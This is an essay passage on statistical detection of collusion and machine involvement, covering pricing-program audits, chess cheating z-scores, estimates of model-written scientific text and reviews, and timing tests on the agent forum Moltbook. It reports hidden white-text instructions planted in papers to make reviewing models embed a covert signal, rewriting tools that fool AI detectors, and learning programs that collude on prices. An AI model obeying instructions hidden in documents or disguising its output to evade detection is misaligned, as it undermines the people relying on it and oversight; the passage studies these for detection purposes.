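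An earlier proposal makes more allowance for firms' mistakes. Hespanhol (2020), in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments*, argues that tests based on the assumption that competing firms price perfectly produce too many false positives. The proposed test allows firms to miss the best price, usually by a little and occasionally by a lot, and flags them only if their misses don't fit that pattern. The only data it needs are prices and a record of outside events that affected demand. But the authority must also make assumptions about how demand depends on prices and how firms' mistakes vary, and wrong assumptions could produce new false positives.

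### Auditing the program itself

A regret audit uses market outcomes, including the results of any experiments the program made. Eschenbaum and Meylahn instead start from the program's learned policy, the rule that determines its next price in every situation. An authority would copy each seller's program, stop the copy from learning further and record the price it would charge in each situation. The authority wouldn't need any price history, cost data or sales figures.

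Suppose both kettle shops' programs work like those in the three-price model described earlier, with prices of £20, £23 and £26. The auditor draws an arrow from each of the nine possible pairs of prices to the pair that would follow it. In a typical collusive case, the arrow from both shops charging £26 leads back to the same pair, so a price history would show only £26. Seven of the other arrows lead to both shops charging £20, and the last leads from that pair back to both charging £26. The low price is the punishment, and both shops must charge it before they can return to the high price. If the programs compete, all nine arrows may lead directly to both shops charging £20.

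The audit measures how many of the routes pass through a single pair of prices. To test the measure, Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained Q-learning programs 1,800 times in a market with 15 prices, which gives 225 possible price pairs. They compared the measure with how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. The correlation was 0.67, which is useful for picking out suspicious programs but too weak to prove that any of them colluded. It was 0.73 among programs that put the most weight on future profits and close to zero among those that put the least weight on them, which hardly ever colluded.

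An audit can miss collusion even when the authority can see the programs' policy. If the programs would punish a price cut by charging £20 forever, prices never return to £26 after a cut, and the measure can make the programs look competitive. The simulated programs rarely learned this strategy. The number of situations also grows very quickly with the number of firms, prices and remembered rounds. Three firms that choose from 15 prices and remember two rounds have more than 11 million. The authority must also make sure that the program it tests is the one the seller uses. Hartline and colleagues mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal, which shows the risk of relying on tests in artificial conditions, as a reason to audit data from real use.

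Eschenbaum and Meylahn say that their screen cannot establish collusion. A bottleneck in the routes could come from a practical limit on the software, or from arbitrary behaviour in a situation it rarely encountered during training. They also have no general threshold above which a program counts as suspicious.

### How similar are honest bidders?

Tests that use only one firm's prices can miss coordination between firms, so an authority may also want to check whether firms' prices move together. To do this, it has to know how closely honest firms' prices move together. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, measured this in auctions on Ethereum, a blockchain that records transactions in blocks. Firms called builders assemble the blocks and bid to have theirs added next. The data cover 24 days, 77,684 bids and 39 bidders.

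Xu and colleagues removed the part of each bid that public information could explain, then calculated the correlation between the remainders for each pair of bidders. To wrongly flag only 5% of honest pairs, a screen of these auctions needed a threshold between +0.50 and +0.81. If honest bidders were independent, a correlation only slightly above zero would be suspicious. The screen would miss any conspiracy that produced a correlation below its threshold.

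Much of the correlation in the raw data came from operators that legally bid under several names. Excluding pairs known to share an operator gave a threshold of +0.81, and also excluding pairs that submitted bids at the same times lowered it to +0.50. The lower threshold assumes that pairs with matching bid times share equipment, which the researchers did not verify. If some of these pairs were real competitors, +0.50 is too low. However, nobody has checked that all the remaining pairs were honest, and any undetected collusion among them would have raised the threshold.

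Observing bidders for longer did not help, because more data give a more precise estimate of how similar two bidders are but don't make honest bidders less similar. Xu and colleagues took 55 pairs of bidders that had bid in at least 3,000 of the same auctions and varied the number of auctions they used by a factor of 30. With more auctions, the correlation that could arise by chance fell from 0.153 to 0.028, but the 95th percentile of the pairs' correlations fell only from 0.910 to 0.893. Some of these pairs share an operator.

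The exact figures probably don't apply elsewhere. Block builders do not run language models, and kettle shops or petrol stations might resemble one another much more or less than block builders do, so an authority using such a screen would need to first measure this similarity in its own market. Xu and colleagues suggest counting independent decision-makers instead of looking for conspiracies. In one day of data, grouping 40 bidding names under 23 operators more than tripled a standard measure of market concentration.

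### People can fail these audits too

Even an audit with no false positives for collusion could not identify who or what had colluded. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compared people with Q-learning programs in the same simple market. Sellers chose a price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheapest seller, paying at most 4. The competitive price was 1.

With two sellers, prices were higher when both were programs than when both were people. A mixed pair charged about the same as two people. With three sellers, replacing one person with a program made the market more competitive. Prices rose as programs replaced more of the people, and could exceed those in all-human markets, especially if the people were inexperienced. A high price is therefore weak evidence of software, and how weak depends on the number of sellers and the experience of the human ones.

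Software may be setting prices even when they are competitive. Bichler and colleagues ran markets in which conventional learning programs competed with each other. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 combinations had ended at competitive prices.

The regret audit comes closest to involving software directly, because it uses the probabilities with which a program chose its prices. But an authority that asks for those probabilities must already know that the seller uses a program. The regret depends only on prices, costs and sales. Two shop owners who each keep kettles at £26 because they can see the other's window would have the same regret as two programs with the same prices, costs and sales. These tests check whether conduct is competitive. A seller that fails one may have colluded or priced badly, but the failure does not show that a machine was responsible.

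## Chess: detecting computer help from the moves

Pricing audits cannot tell a person from a program, partly because nobody knows what either would normally charge. Chess investigators know much more about how people and programs play. Chess programs, called engines, are far stronger than any human, and an investigator can run one on any position to see which move it selects. Records of past games show what people play. Regan (2025) estimates in *Arbiters Corner April 2025* that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat at the board, so almost all of the recorded in-person games are honest.

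Kenneth Regan is a computer scientist who advises FIDE, the international chess federation, on cheating. Using only the moves, which are outcome data, he tests whether a player agreed with a chess engine more often than would be expected of a person of that strength.

### From moves to a z-score

The method begins with a quick screening test that compares each player with the average for their Elo rating, a measure of strength that runs from about 1400 for a club player to 2800 for the best in the world. Regan finds that a player rated 1400 picks the engine's first choice about 39% of the time, one rated 2100 about 50%, and one rated 2800 about 61%. The test leaves out the first eight moves of each game, which players often know by heart.

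If the result looks unusual, a slower full test examines the positions the player actually faced:

1. An engine gives each legal move a value, measured in hundredths of a pawn.
2. A model turns these values into the probability that a player of a given rating would choose each move.
3. Adding up the probabilities over all positions gives the expected number of matches with the engine, and the expected loss of value per move.
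4. The gap between these expectations and the player's actual moves becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the expected result.

The model in the second step is related to those that economists use to predict how commuters choose a route to work. In Regan's *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (2024), the probability of each move is a power of the probability of the best one:

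*pᵢ = p₁ᵃ, where the exponent a is larger for worse moves*

Suppose a position has three reasonable moves, and for a weak player the exponents of the second and third are 2 and 3 (all exponents here are invented). The probabilities must add up to 1, so they are about 54%, 30% and 16%. A stronger player sees the differences between the moves more clearly, so the exponents are larger. If they are 3 and 6, the probabilities become 65%, 27% and 8%. The model uses no information about chess other than the values of the moves.

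*Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) describes the model's two fitted parameters as sensitivity and consistency. Roughly, sensitivity reflects how well a player notices small differences between moves, and consistency reflects how reliably the player avoids large mistakes. Regan's *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (2024) explains that the fitting adjusts the model until its projected matches and loss of value equal the actual ones in a set of past games.

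For matches with the engine, the z-score is

*z = (actual matches − Σpₜ) ÷ √(Σpₜ(1 − pₜ))*

where *pₜ* is the probability of the engine's choice in position *t*. Suppose a player rated 2100 matches the engine on 65 of 100 moves. The screening test expects 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so the player is three standard deviations above average. But suppose the full test finds that 40 of the positions had a nearly obvious best move, which such a player would find 90% of the time, and that the chance in the other 60 was 40%. The expected number of matches is then 36 + 24 = 60 and the standard deviation is about 4.2, so the z-score is only 1.2. Regan says this is the most common outcome of a full test: the player had easier choices than usual.

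FIDE's version combines three z-scores. The first is based on how often the player's moves match the engine's first choice. The second also includes moves that the engine rates as equal to its first choice, since 8–10% of positions have more than one best move. The third is based on how much value the player's moves lost, scaled so that a slip counts for less when one side is already far ahead.

The formula treats moves as independent, but Regan doesn't think they are. Regan's *Data Science Lessons From a Predictive Chess Model* (2023) calls the model "severely underfitted" and "fundamentally incorrect regarding independence", and describes cross-checks against real games as vital for that reason. The error could make high scores look much rarer than they are. If the true standard deviation were 20% larger than the calculated one, a z-score of 5 should be about 4.2, which an honest player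 would reach about once in 65,000 performances instead of once in 3.5 million.

### How many honest players would be flagged?

If the model is right, honest players' z-scores follow the bell curve, and the number of false positives depends only on the threshold and how many performances FIDE checks:

| z-score | Chance that an honest player scores at least this high | Expected false positives in 100,000 honest performances |
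|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 621 |
| 3.00 | 1 in 740 | 135 |
| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 1 |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 |

The figure of 100,000 is realistic, since Regan estimates that FIDE's prize events produce nearly that many results a year, one for each player in each event. A z-score of 3 would be striking if an arbiter had already suspected that player, but someone who searches a year of results will find more than a hundred scores that high from honest players.

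Real screening data are messier than the table. In 2023, Regan's screening placed a player rated in the 1400s five standard deviations above average, although the player had scored only 4 points out of 9. By the bell curve alone, a result that high should occur about once in 35 years of screening at that rate. A more likely explanation is that the broad averages fit that player's positions poorly. Regan accepts only the full test as support for a judgment.

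An out-of-date rating can also cause a false positive, and more data makes this problem worse. Suppose a teenager rated 2100 has improved quickly and now plays like a 2400. By Regan's averages, the player should match the engine on nearly 55% of moves instead of the 50% expected at 2100. Even without any cheating, that adds about 1.5 to the expected z-score over 250 moves and about 3 over 1,000 moves.

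Turk and Polson also warn that officials may test the same player after every round, which raises the overall false-positive rate, just as screening many markets does. They propose a running score that works like a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with £1 and bets against honest play at odds that are fair if the player is honest. For an honest player, the chance that the winnings ever reach £100 is at most 1%, however often anyone checks, so an official could stop at any time without raising the false-positive rate. In their simulations, the false-positive rate stayed within its limit. FIDE has not adopted the method.

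### FIDE's thresholds

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), which took effect on 18 November 2024, presume that a player has cheated if the player's z-score is above 5.00 in person or 4.25 online. If FIDE then brings a case, the player has to rebut the presumption. Below these thresholds, FIDE needs other evidence, such as video or grandmasters' opinions, and can use a z-score of 2.50 or higher to support it. Regan's method is the only one FIDE has approved.

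The online threshold is lower because cheating is more common online (about 2% of players, by Regan's estimate), so a less extreme score gives similar confidence. According to FIDE, the odds that a player at that threshold cheated are about 1,000 to 1.

These thresholds are partly a policy choice. Regan's *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* suggests that 4.75 or even 4.5 might be enough to accuse a player on statistics alone. Honest players would exceed a threshold of 4.5 about 12 times as often as a threshold of 5.

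FIDE's *AC Regulations 2022* (2022) already contained the 5.00 and 2.50 thresholds. At its fourth Council meeting of the year, FIDE (2025) approved fair-play changes to definitions, finances and titles, but not to the regulations that set these thresholds. The current rules treat a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the assumption that somebody is playing too well for their rating, which gives improving teenagers some protection.

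Physical evidence can make the statistics almost unnecessary. According to Chessdom (2025), the case against grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko began with phones at the Spanish team championship in October 2024. FIDE (2025) banned Shevchenko and revoked his grandmaster title.

### The Niemann dispute

On 4 September 2022, the American grandmaster Hans Niemann, then 19, beat the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, at the Sinquefield Cup. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament. Niemann admitted cheating online when he was 12 and 16 but denied ever cheating in person. Carlsen later said that Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

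For FIDE, Regan analysed Niemann's games from the Sinquefield Cup and 13 other in-person events over three years. TarjeiJS reports in *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling* that Regan found no statistical evidence of cheating. FIDE also didn't consider Niemann's large rating rise unusual, according to ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros*. The commission also accepted that statistics can miss cheating among top grandmasters, so Regan's result is weaker evidence of innocence than a very high z-score would have been of guilt.

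Chess.com, where Niemann had played online, published its own investigation in October 2022. The *Hans Niemann Report* (2022), by the site's fair-play team, concluded that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games between 2015 and 2020, some of them for prize money. The events it lists add up to 112 games. Regan agreed that Niemann had cheated online but put the number at 32 to 55 games, less than half the report's count.

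Chess.com also had process evidence from its records of how long Niemann took over each move and when he switched to another screen. A letter attached to the report says he played much better when he switched, but gives no figures. Chess.com also says he confessed in a private call in 2020.

Confessions are the closest thing to ground truth here. The report prints emails in which Chess.com told another suspended player that it might open a new account for him if he acknowledged a violation within 72 hours. He then described cheating in specific games, which makes his confession credible. But an innocent player might still confess to get a new account, so the number of confessions doesn't give Chess.com's false-positive rate.

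The report's data on in-person games show how easily chance can look like a pattern. After the third round of the Sinquefield Cup, the organisers began delaying the broadcast of moves by 15 minutes as a precaution against cheating. Comparing play before and after this change resembles a break test with a date fixed in advance. Niemann's score on Chess.com's measure of playing strength, which runs from 0 to 150, fell from 97 to 86, while Alireza Firouzja's rose by 13 points and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave's fell by 7. Swings of this size mean little with only three rounds before the change and six after it, even though Niemann's drop looks bad for him on its own. Chess.com advised against drawing any conclusion from them and found no concrete statistical evidence that Niemann had cheated in person.

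The economist and grandmaster David Smerdon, quoted in *Niemann Has Likely Cheated In More Than 100 Online Chess Games* (Doggers, 2022), said the report moved the probability of in-person cheating towards 50% "no matter which side you started on". This is odd, because the same likelihood ratio should push everybody in the same direction. It makes sense only if the amount of online cheating surprised Niemann's defenders and the lack of evidence for in-person cheating surprised his accusers.

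Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and another player for $100 million. TIME notes that both his lawsuit and Chess.com's report invoked Regan's work. A judge dismissed the suit, and 404 Media reports that Niemann appealed, then dropped the appeal in an August 2023 settlement. Chess.com reinstated him and stood by its report. In December 2023, FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case* cleared Carlsen of making a reckless accusation, because Niemann's confession and the Chess.com report made the suspicion reasonable. It fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason.

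### Accusations from winning streaks

A more recent case involved much weaker statistics. Starting in 2023, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik publicly questioned other players' online results, mainly because of their winning streaks, accuracy scores and performance ratings. FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) describes a review by Regan, Smerdon and the statistician Jeff Sonas, which also drew on work by Jeffrey Rosenthal. Smerdon applied Kramnik's settings to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found that their streaks were consistent with normal variation. The experts considered accuracy scores and performance ratings unreliable as proof of cheating. Regan examined games from Chess.com's weekly tournament by two of the players Kramnik had questioned, Hikaru Nakamura and Daniel Naroditsky, and found no evidence of cheating.

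Winning streaks mislead because active online players play so many games. Somebody who wins 90% of games has a 1 in 194 chance of winning any particular 50 in a row, but can expect about five separate streaks of at least 50 wins over 10,000 games. An accuser who picks out one of these streaks afterwards ignores all the other games in which a streak could have started.

Kramnik replied that he had only published statistics for others to investigate. In July 2026, FIDE banned him for two years, with the second year suspended, for how he had made his allegations. The commission did not rule on whether his method worked, because he had not fully disclosed it. False positives can do serious harm even if no official body acts on them. Another of the players, David Navara, had told FIDE that the accusations led to panic attacks and suicidal thoughts.

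### What markets lack

A chess investigator can see the whole board, and two players in the same position face the same choice. Two kettle shops with the same price history may have different costs, stocks and customers, which an outsider can't see. An engine can also assess each chess move as a separate decision, and a tournament provides hundreds of moves in varied positions, whereas shops whose prices have settled keep facing the same situation.

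Markets also lack both references that Regan relies on. Nobody has a large collection of prices known to have been set by people, with a rating for each manager's skill. The study of German petrol stations could only compare each station with its own past. Investigators also have no standard pricing program they can run to see what a machine would have charged, since even a single language model may compete or keep prices high depending on its setup.

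Even in chess, the moves alone can't show whether a player had help from an engine or a person. Advice from a strong player could also raise a weaker player's score, and a z-score wouldn't necessarily distinguish that from an engine's help. FIDE can largely ignore the difference because its rules forbid help from both, but a petrol station or a kettle shop may lawfully take advice from either.

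## Scientific papers and peer reviews: estimating the share written with language models

Researchers can compare scientific text with samples of both human and model writing. Chess investigators rely on equivalent references, which market investigators lack. Few scientists wrote with language models before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so researchers can treat earlier papers as human work. They can also generate as many samples of model writing as they need. With both references, they can estimate the share of model-written text in a collection without judging any single document. Inference from outcome data has worked better here than in any of the markets.

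### The mixture model

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, treat a collection as a mixture of two kinds of text:

*observed text = (1 − a) × human text + a × model text*

Here *a* is the share of texts that models wrote or substantially changed. As an invented example, suppose people use the word "intricate" in 1% of abstracts, models use it in 21%, and it now appears in 4%. The 3-point increase is 15% of the 20-point gap between people and models, so *a* is 15%.

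Maximum likelihood gives the same answer by finding the value of *a* that makes the data most probable. If 40 of 1,000 abstracts contain the word, the probability of that result is proportional to

*(0.01 + 0.20a)⁴⁰ × (0.99 − 0.20a)⁹⁶⁰*

which is highest at *a* = 0.15. A single word in 1,000 abstracts leaves a lot of uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 21%.

Liang and colleagues therefore used all adjectives except technical terms, and counted sentences instead of whole documents. For each sentence they calculated *P*, the probability that a person would use exactly those adjectives and no others, and *Q*, the same probability for a model. They then chose the *a* that maximises the sum, over all sentences, of

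*log((1 − a) × P + a × Q)*

*P* is the product of the rate at which people use each adjective in the sentence and one minus the rate for each adjective not in it. This treats adjectives as independent, a mistake like the mathematician's in the Collins trial, so the method needed testing on text of known origin.

### Peer reviews before and after ChatGPT

The human word rates came from reviews written for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2018 and 2022. For the model rates, the researchers gave a language model the same papers and reviewing instructions. They mixed model-written reviews with human reviews from later years or other conferences, set the model-written share at known values from 0% to 25%, and estimated *a* for each mixture. The error stayed below 1.8 percentage points for two conferences and below 2.4 for a third. The best alternative method, which classified the texts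 one by one, was off by up to 6.2 points on ICLR reviews and 11.2 on the others.

The estimates for real reviews rose sharply after ChatGPT's release:

| Conference | Share of sentences before ChatGPT | Share in the first reviews after it |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% |

The true share in the first column must have been close to zero, so those figures are roughly what the method produces when no text was written with a language model. Reviews for 15 journals in the Nature group showed no significant increase. Estimates were higher for reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, when one would expect reviewers to take shortcuts.

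In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 1,121,912 papers and preprints. They estimated that by September 2024 models had substantially changed 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts and 7.7% of those in mathematics abstracts. On mixtures of known composition, the error was under 3.5 percentage points. The method tends to overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones, and its estimates for November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, were 2.4% to 3.4%. Only 2 of 200 computer science papers from February 2024 disclosed using a language model.

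### Counting surplus words

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) analyzed 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 without using samples of model text. They projected each word's frequency in 2024 from its trend in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far the actual frequency exceeded the projection. They adapted this method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

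"Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that models had processed at least 5.2% of all abstracts. This is a lower bound because a model doesn't put "potential" into every abstract it edits. To raise the bound, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rare words gave 13.6% and a separate group of ten common words gave 13.4%, so they put the lower bound for 2024 at 13.5%.

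A change in research topics is unlikely to explain the surplus words of 2024. New topics change vocabulary mostly through nouns, such as "coronavirus". Nearly all the surplus words were style words that could appear in a paper on any subject, and two-thirds of these were verbs.

The newest estimates are much higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied about 1.2 million open-access papers and tightened the bound. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", when the earlier trend predicted 33%. The simple surplus is 17 points. But a model could add "these" only to abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, which were 67% of the total, so the better bound is 17 ÷ 67, or 25%. In general,

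*share using models ≥ (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)*

Holzwarth and colleagues tried many groups of words and kept the highest reliable lower bound. With the best groups, nearly every paper contained at least one of the words, so they treat the result as an estimate of the share rather than just a minimum. The estimate for December 2025 was 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers.

The 89% includes every paper that used a language model for any part of its text. In random passages of 255 words, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. The 89% also can't be compared directly with the 22.5% for computer science, which is a share of sentences.

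In a simulation, Holzwarth and colleagues recovered the correct share to within two percentage points. However, the simulated words occurred independently of one another and people's use of them never changed, so the simulation tested the arithmetic and was an easier test than Liang and colleagues' mixtures of real reviews. Surveys give some outside support. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents said they used language models for help with writing.

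### Do people now write like models?

The surplus method depends on knowing how people would have written without language models. If people pick up words that the models use unusually often and then use them in their own unaided writing, the method counts that writing as model-written.

Some of this change in word use has happened in speech. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed podcasts, using a classifier to exclude scripted episodes. They compared the use of "delve" with that of other words that had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its expected level 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It then fell to 15% below that level, perhaps because people had learned to recognise it as a sign of ChatGPT.

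The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that favoured one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the players described new pictures. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

Imitation on this scale can't explain why "delves" became 28 times as common as expected in abstracts. I am less sure about common words. "These" appeared in 50% of abstracts when 33% was expected, an increase of about half, and a drift like the one for "delve" in podcasts would account for most of it. But "delve" was an extreme case, and nobody has shown that "these" drifted that far.

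Even a smaller drift in people's own word habits would change the estimate noticeably. Holzwarth and colleagues report that 95% of full papers in 2025 contained at least one word from a fixed group, and from this they estimate that 68% of papers involved a model. That implies they expected about 84% of papers to contain one of the words without models. If people's own habits had raised that share to 88%, the estimate would fall to about 58%. Writers who deliberately avoid the well-known words have the opposite effect, making the estimate too low. Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which effect is stronger, though they expect both to be small compared with direct editing by models.

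### When the models change

The mixture method has a different weak point, the sample of model text. In the "intricate" example, if a newer model used the word in 11% of abstracts instead of 21%, the same 4% would imply a share of 30%, twice the earlier answer.

Estimates for real papers have differed by about this much. Holzwarth and colleagues report that two teams used samples of model text to estimate the model-written share of computer science abstracts in early 2024, with one getting 35% and the other 18%. We can't tell which is right from the tests on known mixtures, because they show only that a method works when authors use models roughly as the researchers did.

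Word preferences also change from one model to the next. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 favours "delve" much less than earlier GPT models did. The surplus method doesn't need a sample of model text, but its list of marker words comes from 2024 and will become less useful as newer models use those words less.

### Editing or writing?

A reviewer may ask a model to correct grammar, turn rough notes into paragraphs, or read the paper and write the whole review. In Liang and colleagues' tests, correcting grammar and typing errors barely changed the estimate, but reviews that a model expanded from a short outline counted almost fully as model text. Their estimate of 10.6% for ICLR may therefore include many reviewers who formed their own opinions and had ChatGPT write them up. Liang and colleagues doubt that many reviewers had it write the entire review.

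Some conferences allow reviewers to polish their prose with a model but not to delegate their judgment to it, so the distinction between the two matters. For ICLR's 2026 conference, the detection company Pangram Labs claimed that models had written 21% of reviews entirely. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's detector, EditLens, with a new one on the reviews of about 600 of the papers. EditLens labelled 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and 32% as human writing refined by AI. The new detector's figures were 5% and 61%. The detectors' totals for reviews with any AI involvement are similar (56% and 66%), but their estimates of fully AI-generated reviews differ almost fivefold.

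*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of reviewers after ICML, another machine-learning conference. Of the respondents who had been forbidden to use language models, 22.5% said they had used one. Among those allowed limited help, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers responded, and rule-breakers may have been less willing to answer.

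### From a share to an accusation

As with the flagged markets, a correct estimate of the share doesn't show which texts a model wrote. In the "intricate" example, people wrote about a fifth of the 40 abstracts that contain the word, and nearly 80% of all the model-written abstracts don't contain it.

Detectors that judge individual texts use far more than one word. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five of them on human reviews from 2017 or earlier and on versions that models had polished, expanded from notes or written from scratch. The table shows how often four of the detectors labelled each kind as AI-generated, using the harder set of model-made reviews:

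| Detector | Human | Human, polished by a model | Expanded from a person's main points | Written by a model from a basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 3.1% | 92.6% | 97.0% |
| GPTZero | 1.0% | 3.4% | 89.4% | 96.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.2% | 4.6% | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.1% | 21.6% |

The two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, are good at separating purely human reviews from purely machine-written ones. However, the human reviews were public, so the detectors may have trained on them, which would inflate their scores. Most of their false positives are reviews that people wrote themselves and polished with a model, which the rules may allow. NeurIPS 2025 had over 75,000 reviews. If every reviewer had used a model only for polishing, a 3% error rate would have meant about 2,250 false accusations.

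Detectors become less reliable when text has been rewritten to avoid detection. When Saha and colleagues ran model-written reviews through a program that rewrites text to look human, the share Pangram labelled as AI fell from 100% to 45%. GPTZero still labelled 87% of them as AI, but it also labelled 66% of the polished human reviews as AI after they went through the same program. An honest reviewer who used such a program to avoid suspicion could therefore be wrongly flagged.

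*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) checked Pangram against complaints from researchers who believed that a model had reviewed their ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram had labelled 50 of the 58 disputed reviews as fully AI-generated. This suggests that it can catch such reviews, but gives little evidence about false positives, because the researchers already suspected the reviews being checked.

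Longer documents should allow more reliable judgments. Pangram splits a paper into passages and labels each one. If 3% of polished passages are falsely flagged, each independently, a 20-passage paper has practically no chance of having half of its passages flagged. NeurIPS rejected 178 position papers in 2026 partly because of their share of flagged passages. But Saha and colleagues caution that one author's style may cause errors in many passages at once. Twenty passages by the same person may then be little more informative than a few, just as 60 months of correlated prices can carry only as much information as 11 independent months.

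### Non-native writers

The best-known false positives come from early detectors. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes a test in which seven of them misclassified, on average, more than half of a set of English-exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Many detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Learners tend to use common words and simple sentences, which makes their writing predictable.

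It would be wrong to apply that error rate to current detectors, but later evidence is patchy. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, replied that its false-positive rate differed significantly between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, so the original explanation doesn't hold for every language. *Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that higher scores for non-native academic writing may also come from the subject, the conventions of the discipline or the author's habits.

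Estimates for whole collections can partly avoid the problem, because the human sample includes papers that non-native English speakers wrote before 2022. A large change in who publishes could still distort the estimates.

### Planting a marker

Conference organisers can get stronger evidence by hiding instructions for language models in the papers they send to reviewers. According to Saha and colleagues, ICML 2026 used white text to tell any model that read the file to work a covert signal into its review. This method lets organisers set a firm limit on the chance of even one false accusation across the whole conference, which they can't do by judging style. It doesn't catch reviewers who give a model only their own notes.

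### Can a text reveal which model wrote it?

In *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) study the separate problem of identifying which model wrote a text. They prove that two models can be impossible to tell apart when they can produce exactly the same texts and differ only in how often they produce each one.

If two models answer only "yes" or "no", and one says "yes" 60% of the time and the other 40%, a random sample of 1,000 answers would easily separate them. But the proof allows an adversary to arrange the examples, and an endless alternation of "yes" and "no" would not show which model produced it. Cebrian and colleagues describe attribution as "provably impossible, even with unlimited data" in realistic settings, which goes further than their proof. They acknowledge that random samples could reveal the difference in frequencies.

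The result is most relevant to an attacker who chooses which texts to release. It does not undermine the mixture method, which compares people with models and uses the frequencies that the adversary hides. The number of candidate models is a more practical obstacle. Cebrian and colleagues counted the possible variants that could be made by combining published models with published training datasets. There were more than 30,000 by 2025, and the number had been doubling about every six months.

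### Text is not action

All these methods detect only model-written text, so they cannot show whether an agent acted autonomously. A biologist who asks a model to improve the English in a draft may leave the same surplus words as an agent that analyses the data, writes the paper and submits it without being told to. On a social network where agents write every post, an estimate of nearly 100% would be correct but would not show which posts the agents' owners had dictated.

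## Moltbook: telling autonomous agents from human-directed ones by timing

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents, laid out like Reddit, that opened on 28 January 2026. People can read it, but only agents are supposed to post. Most of them run on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to its owner's computer and accounts. OpenClaw wakes the agent on a schedule, called the heartbeat, to work through a list of tasks. Since software writes nearly everything on the site, the dispute about Moltbook has mostly been over whether an agent came up with a post by itself or its owner told it what to write.

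The posts that started the dispute appeared within days. Agents discussed whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism, and published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". Fortune (2026) compared the alarm over a supposed secret language with a 2017 experiment at Facebook, in which bots drifted away from English because of their training. The magazine thought the explanation on Moltbook was almost certainly different and gave no reason to fear an uprising.

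Other observers doubted that agents were behind the posts. In *On Moltbook*, Schneier (2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article that attributes many of the viral comments to people posing as bots. Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which develops agents for businesses, told the magazine that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". Owners have to set up their agents, but that doesn't mean they direct each post.

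*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, and an unsecured database let anyone post as any of them. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several famous screenshots came from marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* proposes asking whether a post has a real cause. For example, if an agent complains that its owner makes it work on a cryptocurrency site, the question is whether that job exists. The owner would know, but forum readers can see only the post.

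### Regular gaps as a sign of autonomy

Li tried to answer the question from the times of the posts. At first, Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would therefore post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person might prompt an agent at any time. The measure is the coefficient of variation, which cartel researchers use for prices:

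*CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap*

If an agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the average is 4 hours and the CoV is about 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours have the same average but a CoV of about 1.16.

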